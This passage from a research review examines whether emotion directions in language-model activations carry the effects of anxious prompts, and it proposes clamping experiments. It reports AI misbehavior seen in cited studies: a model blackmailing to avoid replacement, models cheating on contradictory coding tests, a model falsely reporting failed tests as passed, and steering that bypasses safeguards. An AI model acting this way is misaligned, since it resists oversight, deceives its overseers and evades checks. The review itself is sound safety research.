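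Accuracy and agent success followed an inverted U, falling when any dimension was pushed far in either direction. Sun and colleagues compare this with the effect of arousal on people. An inverted U would also appear if any large disturbance damaged the model, so they repeated the logic test while steering with randomly chosen features. This reduced the variation in accuracy along valence from 34.1 to 3.4 percent of average accuracy, so the emotion features have an effect that random ones don't. The control supports the large drops at the extremes more than the small gains near the middle.

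The best valence also depended on the task, with mildly negative valence best for safety and agent tasks and neutral to positive valence best for accuracy. The agent's planning and decision-making changed much more than its execution, which mostly involved using tools. The agent calls the model many times, so a small bias at each step could add up.

The safety result for dominance is hard to interpret because the model often gave a generic "I cannot answer" at high dominance, so some of the 68.3 percent reduction probably reflects refusals rather than better judgment. In gpt-oss-20B, a second model the researchers tested, settings for high excitement or confidence could instead bypass its safeguards. Accuracy on the logic test showed a similar peak in both models.

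### Steering strengths and ordinary prompts

Whether these effects apply to prompts depends partly on how far a prompt moves the same activations. The best comparison is the study by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, where the "task badness" reading rose by 2.3 percent of the activation's length in the ten turns before a model cheated. On the scale used for Claude, that is a shift of 0.023, about half the 0.05 that raised blackmail from 22 to 72 percent. The direction and the model differ, but the comparison suggests that 0.05 is not absurdly large.

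Changes in tone appear to have less effect than steering. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, rephrasing questions positively lowered the sadness reading by 0.007. If that reading is also a cosine similarity, steering at 0.05 is about seven times as strong as the rephrasing.

Constant steering at a strength of 0.05 may have more effect than a brief natural peak of the same size, because it lasts longer. Sofroniew and colleagues steered throughout the blackmail evaluation, while natural emotion readings rise and fall with the text. In one unsteered blackmail transcript, the "desperate" reading was low during a news article, jumped at a panicked email about the affair and dropped again at the end.

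The researchers also measured "desperate" readings without steering. They wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each 50 times. The model blackmailed more often in versions with higher "desperate" readings just before the reply. We would expect this if the prompt affects blackmail through the "desperate" direction, but six prompts are very few. The versions presumably also differed in how strongly the emails motivated blackmail, which could have raised both the reading and the blackmail rate without one causing the other.

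### Why steering cannot identify a prompt's route

Steering shows that changing an emotion direction can change behavior, but a prompt can produce the same behavior through a different mechanism. For example, a stressful message might raise cheating as much as steering does mainly because it includes a sentence that permits shortcuts.

Steering downward is more relevant to the question. In one scenario, the model resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time without steering and never did when "desperate" was steered by −0.05. This suggests that blackmail requires activation along that direction to stay above some level. But steering subtracts a fixed amount, which may differ from the amount the prompt added. If the emails had raised the activation by 0.01, steering by −0.05 would leave it 0.04 below its starting point, lower than either the original prompt or a neutral one would produce.

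The name of a direction is also only a hypothesis about what it represents. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested whether fixed word vectors, which are the same in every context, contain enough information to identify emotions in stories that never name them. They largely do, because such stories contain many related words. In one "desperate" story, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. Adding the "desperate" direction might therefore strengthen ideas of loss, urgency and having no alternatives. In that case, the increase in cheating would still be real, but a prompt that describes a deadline could produce it without any emotional language.

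### Strategic games and random directions

A further worry is that almost any disturbance of a model's activations may change its decisions. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered 23 small models along directions for six emotions while the models played strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They measured both the size of the changes and whether they went the way that studies of people predict:

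drift = average of |steered decision − neutral decision| / range of possible decisions

aligned drift = average of *s* × (steered decision − neutral decision) / range of possible decisions

Here *s* is 1 if the human studies predict an increase, −1 if they predict a decrease and 0 if they predict neither.

When the models reasoned before answering, a random direction produced slightly more drift than the emotion directions in all 23 models (0.401 versus 0.393 in Llama-3.2-1B, for example). The size of a change in behavior is therefore not evidence that emotion caused it. Aligned drift does distinguish emotion directions from random ones, at 0.063 versus 0.006 in Llama-3.2-1B, but no model's average exceeded 0.074. Aligned drift was close to zero in all three Gemma 3 models, although their decisions changed about as much as those of other models.

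The results for fear are especially uncertain. Lin and colleagues checked their directions by steering one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 models and asking the models to name their emotion. At a strength of 1, the "anger" direction made anger the most likely answer in 20 of 88 layers, while the "fear" direction did not make fear the most likely answer in any layer, even at a strength of 10. The main experiment steered a third of the layers at once, which may have worked better, but only at strengths up to 1.5.

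The random directions in this study had much larger effects than the random features in E-STEER. Sofroniew's blackmail results are less open to the objection that the effects come from a general disturbance, which would not make "desperate" increase blackmail and "sad" reduce it. Pushing in opposite directions also had opposite effects.

### Risk-taking, stereotyping and exploration

Fear and risk offer the most direct comparison between prompts and steering. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used both methods on the same model, Qwen3-4B, which reasoned before answering. The prompts told the model to take on an emotion through a persona or a short scene. One task offered a choice between a certain amount *S* and a gamble that pays *G* with probability *p*. The researchers fitted a curve to the choices:

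P(gamble) = σ(τ × (*pG* − *S*) + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The term *pG* − *S* is the gamble's average advantage over the certain amount. It is $5 when the choice is between a 10 percent chance of $100 and a certain $5. τ measures how strongly this advantage influences the choice, and *b* is a general inclination toward or away from gambling. If τ is 1 and *b* is 0, the model takes this gamble more than 99 percent of the time. Lowering *b* to −6 reduces that to 27 percent, but the model would still take a gamble with a $10 advantage about 98 percent of the time.

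Given a choice between a gamble and a certain amount, Qwen3-4B almost always chose the option with the higher average payoff when no emotion was induced. With a fear prompt, it almost never gambled, even when the odds were clearly favorable. Steering it toward fear also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more as the gamble's advantage grew. An anger prompt made it gamble more, even when the certain amount was higher than the gamble's average payoff.

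The reasoning before the answers also differed. After emotional prompts, it was neutral in tone and focused on the instruction, for instance that the model should avoid gambles because the user wanted it to show fear. Under steering, the reasoning became emotional. This suggests that the prompts worked largely through the instruction to act out a feeling. An anxious story with no such instruction could have a different effect, but Tak and colleagues did not test one.

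In another task, the model chose between a gamble with known odds of 50 percent and one with unknown odds. A sadness prompt made it somewhat more likely to choose the known odds, but steering toward sadness made it less likely. If the prompt had worked mainly by activating this sadness direction, both should have shifted the choice the same way.

Directions built without emotional text can also bear on risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) built such directions for Gemma-2-9B from the model's own choices and valuations of gambles. A fear direction may overlap with them, and steering along it after removing the overlap would show how much of its effect is specific to fear. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that emotional steering shifted the threshold at which a model that processes both images and text judged something hazardous.

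Only one steering result on social bias is relevant to the anxiety experiments, and it is null. Tak and colleagues gave the model balanced evidence about a possible violation, along with a cue about the person's social category or role. Neither anger nor sadness, whether induced by prompts or by steering, reliably changed how closely the model's judgments followed the stereotype. The researchers suggest that the model may have made few snap judgments because it reasoned before every answer. They did not test fear, the basic emotion closest to anxiety.

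Apparently no one has tested how steering affects exploration in gambling games. Ho and colleagues induced emotion with written scenes, and their results for anger varied between models. Their game would suit a steering experiment because the models are open and a researcher could compare the effect of a scene with the effect of steering along the matching emotion direction under the same rules. The experiment would need random directions of equal length as a control.

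## Testing whether emotion directions carry a prompt's effect

To measure how much of a story's effect passes through an emotion direction, a researcher has to vary the prompt and the activations' projection onto that direction independently, including in combinations that never occur naturally, such as an anxious story with the fear projection of a neutral one. No published study appears to have done this with an anxiety-inducing story, although several from 2026 come close.

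### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y(prompt, projection) be a model's average behavior, such as its percentage of biased answers, for a given prompt and a given projection on an emotion direction. Let M(anxious) and M(neutral) be the projections that an anxious and a neutral story produce by themselves. An ordinary prompt experiment measures the total effect:

total effect = Y(anxious, M(anxious)) − Y(neutral, M(neutral))

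The direct effect is what the anxious story still does when the projection stays at its neutral value:

direct effect = Y(anxious, M(neutral)) − Y(neutral, M(neutral))

The indirect effect is the part that passes through the projection. A researcher can estimate it by taking the anxious projection away from the anxious story, or by adding it to the neutral one:

indirect effect by removal = Y(anxious, M(anxious)) − Y(anxious, M(neutral))

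indirect effect by insertion = Y(neutral, M(anxious)) − Y(neutral, M(neutral))

Suppose that an experiment produces these percentages of biased answers:

| | Neutral projection | Anxious projection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral story | 30% | 33% |
| Anxious story | 40% | 45% |

The total effect is 45 − 30 = 15 points, and the direct effect is 40 − 30 = 10 points. Removing the emotion direction gives an indirect effect of 45 − 40 = 5 points, a third of the total. Inserting it gives 33 − 30 = 3 points, a fifth of the total.

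Both estimates are correct. Removal measures how much bias would disappear if the story had not changed the projection, and insertion measures how much bias the projection adds without the story. The 2-point difference is an interaction, meaning bias that appears only when the anxious story and the anxious projection occur together. For example, a high projection might make the model draw more on the story's theme of being judged by strangers, which a passage about Antarctica lacks. A small part of the difference comes from measuring bias in percentages rather than odds. The same proportional change in odds that raises 30 percent to 33 percent would raise 40 percent to 43.4 percent.

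Removal and insertion can disagree much more than this. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that removing an empathy direction from a Gemma model lowered a classifier's rating of how well its replies showed understanding, while adding the direction had no measurable effect. A study that reports only one of the two may therefore be misleading.

### Clamping the projection

Filling in the two unnatural cells of the table requires setting the projection to a chosen value, *m*. Clamping does this:

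*h*(new) = *h* + (*m* − (*h* · *d*) / ‖*d*‖) × *d* / ‖*d*‖

The term in parentheses is the difference between the current projection and the target, so each activation moves just far enough for its projection to reach the target. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation (2.5, 4) had a projection of 2.5 on the anxiety direction, and the neutral mean had a projection of 1. Clamping the projection to 1 gives (1, 4), with the second entry unchanged.

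Steering by −2 would instead give (0.5, 4), and ablation, which sets the projection to zero, would give (0, 4). Both overshoot the neutral value.

The target values should come from the same model reading the neutral story followed by the same question. The researcher records the projection at each token of the question and at the colon after "Assistant", then imposes those values during the anxious run. The researcher should also measure the projection again afterward, because the intervention may not work as intended. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports that one method reduced the projection by only about 40 percent, because the direction removed at each layer did not match the one being measured.

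Clamping the anxiety projection can be compared with whole-state patching, a cruder intervention that *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) defines as replacing an entire activation with the one from another run. If patching in the neutral activation at the colon token removes 12 of the 15 points and clamping the anxiety projection there removes 5, then most of the effect that passes through the colon lies outside the anxiety direction.

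### Removing emotion directions while the prompt is present

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also steered Qwen3.6-27B on coding tasks with contradictory tests by subtracting various directions at a strength of 0.25. Without steering, the model cheated in 97 percent of runs on one task.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
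| Hard task, but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, emotional part only | 33% |
| Task badness, remaining part only | 70% |

Subtracting a random direction left the cheating rate unchanged. Subtracting the direction for nostalgia, an emotion unrelated to failing tests, lowered the rate by 14 points, so some of the 33-point drop from subtracting the desperation direction may not be specific to desperation. Still, the emotional part of the task-badness direction had more than twice the effect of the rest of that direction.

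These subtractions were far larger than the rise of 2.3 percentage points in the task-badness reading that occurred naturally before the model cheated. Subtracting 25 percent of the activation's length lowered the reading from about 6 percent to about −19 percent. Subtracting 12.5 percent lowered cheating by 14 points, to 83 percent. If smaller subtractions have proportional effects, undoing the natural rise would lower cheating by 14 × 2.3 / 12.5 = 2.6 points. The researchers think this comparison understates the direction's natural role because they steered at only one layer, but they also expect the direction to explain only part of the cheating.

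Doubling the strength to 0.5 eliminated cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed when the output showed it had failed. A large subtraction can therefore stop a behavior by making the model misread the situation that leads to it.

The results also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, which had access to a forbidden function that returned the answers, subtracting task badness lowered cheating from 18.7 to 4.0 percent, but adding it did not raise cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, adding task badness raised cheating on the contradictory tests and subtracting it lowered cheating, but steering had no effect on a business task with ambiguous rules about copying a competitor's work.

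The failure messages in these experiments were plain test output. Tagliabue and colleagues instead prompted models with 100 emotionally hostile conversations, in which a user insulted the model, repeatedly rejected its work, denied that it was a person, made it doubt itself or accused it of moral failure. They changed the weights of 25 open models so that the models could no longer write to their activations along directions for pain, fear, negative emotion or combinations of these. As a control, they did the same with a random direction.

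In 24 of the 25 models, the replies stayed essentially the same. Only Gemma 2 2B changed, sometimes treating the hostility as a joke after its pain directions were removed. It did this in up to 26 of 100 replies, but never when it was unmodified or when fear, negative emotion or a random direction was removed instead.

This null result is weak, as Tagliabue and colleagues explain, because the unmodified models mostly agreed with the user or said that AI has no feelings, so there was no visible distress for the removal to reduce. The conversations were also a poor test for fear because the researchers had chosen them for high pain readings. Threats to shut the model down had a fear reading of 0.70 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.16 across all kinds of mistreatment, but the 100 conversations included no such threats.

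In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) put negative emotional sentences before requests. Every sentence lowered the model's projections on valence and arousal directions, and the one with the largest shift also increased refusals by 30 percent. However, they did not hold the projections at their neutral values while the sentences were present, so the wording could have increased refusals in a way that did not depend on the projections.

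They instead froze the scores of 21 words typical of refusing or complying, such as "can't" and "Here". In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered refusals from 86.5 to 26.0 percent without steering and from 90.0 to 44.0 percent with arousal steered downward. Steering therefore raised refusals by 3.5 points with the scores free to vary and by 18 points with them frozen. Freezing the scores did not block steering's effect, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that steering works through these words. One possible reason is that the frozen values came from the start of each reply, where steering may already have changed them.

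Other studies change a model's activations on emotional text but measure only the emotion the model expresses or names. *Centered Ablation* (2026) removes a direction such as "afraid" while a model writes about a frightened character, then checks whether the story still shows fear. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) copies activations from one emotional passage into another and checks which emotion the model names. The October 2026 review *Do bots feel bad?* concludes that no one has yet tested whether valence-like states in language models bias their thinking as moods do in people and animals.

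### Six versions of the blackmail prompt

The nearest evidence from Claude comes from the six versions of the blackmail scenario. Sofroniew and colleagues found more blackmail when the "desperate" reading was higher and when the "calm" reading was lower. Both patterns held on the prompt, at the colon after "Assistant" and on the fixed opening words of the reply, all of which come before the model decides whether to blackmail.

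The 300 runs used only six versions of the prompt, with 50 runs each. The text up to the end of the fixed opening is identical in every run of a version, so readings taken at any one point in it have only six distinct values. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the .05 level. These readings also cannot explain why the same prompt led to blackmail in some runs and not in others. Readings averaged over the rest of the transcript vary between runs, but they partly reflect the model's decision.

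The versions also differ in content, which is a larger problem. Suppose one version gives the model seven minutes before its replacement and another gives it a week. The shorter deadline could both raise the "desperate" reading and rule out slower options, such as appealing to another executive. The reading and the blackmail rate would then rise together even if the reading didn't influence the decision.

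*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues generally for this alternative. It suggests that a model continues the pattern that fits its situation, and that the "desperate" direction becomes active because such situations appear alongside desperation in the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, since steering along that direction changed the blackmail rate even when the prompt stayed the same. But it could account for most of the difference between the six versions.

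Differences between prompts can account for most of the variation in other internal measurements too. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), the choice of prompt explained 64 percent of the variation in a score meant to identify the parts of a model responsible for social bias.

Clamping would separate the two explanations. A researcher could run the prompt version that produces the most blackmail, hold "desperate" at its value in the version that produces the least, and measure how much of the difference in blackmail rates disappears. This would need more than 50 runs per condition. At a blackmail rate near 50 percent, the difference between two sets of 50 runs has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss an indirect effect of 10 points.

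### Tracing the effect of an irrelevant number

Researchers have traced prompt effects through models for biases unrelated to emotion. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number can pull a later estimate toward it. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied how this happens in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and their instruction-tuned versions.

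They turned 100 numerical questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. In one, the correct answer is 27 days, the low anchor is 15 and the high anchor is 49. A sentence about a slot machine introduces the anchor before the question. The control prompt has the same sentence with a string of X's in place of the number, chosen to take up the same number of tokens. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to the anchor:

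*m* = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

Logits are the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities. Anchors lowered *m* in all four models, by an average of 0.12 to 7.10 depending on the model and the anchor.

To find the route, Owusu and colleagues treated each model as a network of components joined by connections. They ranked the connections by how much the anchor changed the signal and how sensitive *m* was to that change. Next they ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked connections at their control values and gave all the others the values from the anchored prompt:

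share recovered = (*m* with kept connections − *m* anchored) / (*m* control − *m* anchored)

If *m* is 2 with the control prompt, −1 with the anchor and 1.7 with the kept connections, the share recovered is 2.7 / 3 = 0.9. In the base version of Qwen with low anchors, 5 percent of the connections recovered 0.917 of the difference. Random sets of connections recovered much less. The connections found with low anchors also worked well with high ones, but connections found in the instruction-tuned Qwen recovered only 0.291 of the difference in the base version. Connections that carry an effect in one version of a model may therefore not carry it in another.

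The method would also suit an anxious story. Owusu and colleagues chose connections for their effect on *m*, regardless of what those connections represent, so the same search would show where a story's effect travels but not whether the signal is related to anxiety. A researcher would also have to measure how much of that signal lies along an emotion direction.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines other biases, in which cues in the prompt flip a model's answer. Steering with a single direction built for the particular bias recovered only 7 to 20 percent of the flipped cases, compared with under 5 percent for a random direction. A general fear direction would probably do no better, since it isn't built for the task.

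The answer format can also hide an effect. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, 66 percent of the questions showed anchoring in both expected directions with nine answer options, but only 12 percent did with three. The bias benchmark used with anxious stories has three options.

### Controls for a decisive test

A neutral story should match the anxious one in everything except emotion. Otherwise, an effect attributed to anxiety may come from the topic, the grammatical person or the presence of any passage at all. In the bias experiments, neutral text raised bias as much as anxious text did. Rewriting the anxious story is better than choosing an unrelated passage. For example, the neutral version could describe the same car accident with the same narrator and word count, but leave out the racing heart.

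Dokme and colleagues rewrote their emotional arithmetic and science problems in neutral language. The neutral rewrite restored the correct answer in 70.3 percent of the 6,388 cases in which a model had solved the original problem but failed the emotional version. Some of these cases would have recovered after any rewording, because the model had already solved the original, so a second emotional rewrite is needed for comparison. Telling the model to ignore emotional language is no substitute for neutral text, because it increased the loss of accuracy in five of eight models.

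The emotion direction should come from text unrelated to the prompts under study, or clamping it will also remove differences in instructions and topic. Choosing a direction because it changes the behavior is also risky. *Whose Effect Is It?* warns that the objective used to learn a set of directions can inflate their apparent effect.

Even when an emotion direction is built from independent text, other choices in building it affect the result. Tagliabue and colleagues' pain and fear directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58 when both were built by contrast with neutral text, but 0.12 when the pain direction was built by contrast with a mixture that included fearful sentences. Clamping the fear direction could therefore remove much or little of a neighboring state, and a convincing result should hold for directions built in more than one way.

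Changing activations along random directions tests how much any disturbance of the same size would change behavior. Clamping a random direction to its neutral value does almost nothing, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, anxious and neutral activations barely differ along it. A fair control instead moves the activation along the random direction by the same distance as the anxiety clamp does. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) follows a similar rule when removing sets of emotion directions. It matches the size of the change for each example and uses 50 random sets per model. If the anxiety clamp lowers bias by 5 points and equally large random changes lower it by 4, only 1 point is specific to anxiety. An unrelated emotion, like nostalgia in the cheating experiment, is a stricter control because it also affects the tone of the output.

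Claude represents the user's emotion and the emotion of the reply almost independently, so the test needs a separate direction for each. Clamping only the ordinary "afraid" direction would leave the representation of a frightened user unchanged, and any effect that passed through that representation would wrongly count as direct. Clamping each direction alone and then both together would show which one carries the effect.

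Tagliabue and colleagues found a related contrast in open models. Just before the reply, fear readings were higher when users described their own suffering (0.38 standard deviations) than when they mistreated the model (0.16). Pain readings were lower when users described their suffering (−0.60) than when they mistreated the model (0.43). In these models, a fear direction may mostly reflect the user's situation.

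The activations also have to be measured before the behavior occurs. This was not clearly the case in the two studies where activations and behavior seemed not to match. For a single-letter answer, measuring at the colon after "Assistant" is early enough. If the model reasons before it answers, the clamp has to continue through the reasoning, because emotional words there could raise the projection again.

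Finally, the clamp should cover the story's tokens as well as the reply. Berg and Kaiser (2026) show why in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had models describe two meaningless places, with labels such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and then choose one. In one version, the models wrote all the text without steering. The researchers then reprocessed that text, adding a positive or negative direction only on the tokens about one zone, and switched the steering off before the models chose.

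The models favored a zone more when the steering on its tokens had been more positive, even though the visible words were the same in every condition. The effect was robust in five of seven models, while steering along random directions had much smaller effects centered near zero. The steering had changed the keys and values that the models store for earlier tokens, and these influenced the later choice. An anxious story could work the same way. A clamp that began at the reply would leave this influence in place, so the influence would be mistaken for a direct effect. Clamping the story alone, the reply alone, and both together would show where the emotion direction matters.

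*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) points out that replacing early activations at the tokens where two prompts differ comes close to replacing the prompt itself. Clamping one direction on the story's tokens changes much less, but it could still distort how the model reads the story, just as the strongest steering made Qwen mistake failed tests for passed ones. Asking the model a few factual questions, such as where the accident happened, would reveal such a distortion.

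The test also has to be large enough to measure part of an already modest effect. To have the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, it needs about 1,500 independent answers per condition to distinguish 45 from 40 percent, and about 3,800 to distinguish 33 from 30 percent. Repeated answers after the same story are not independent, so the experiment needs many stories as well as many questions. Recording the model's scores for each option, as Owusu and colleagues did, would avoid the noise of sampling individual answers.
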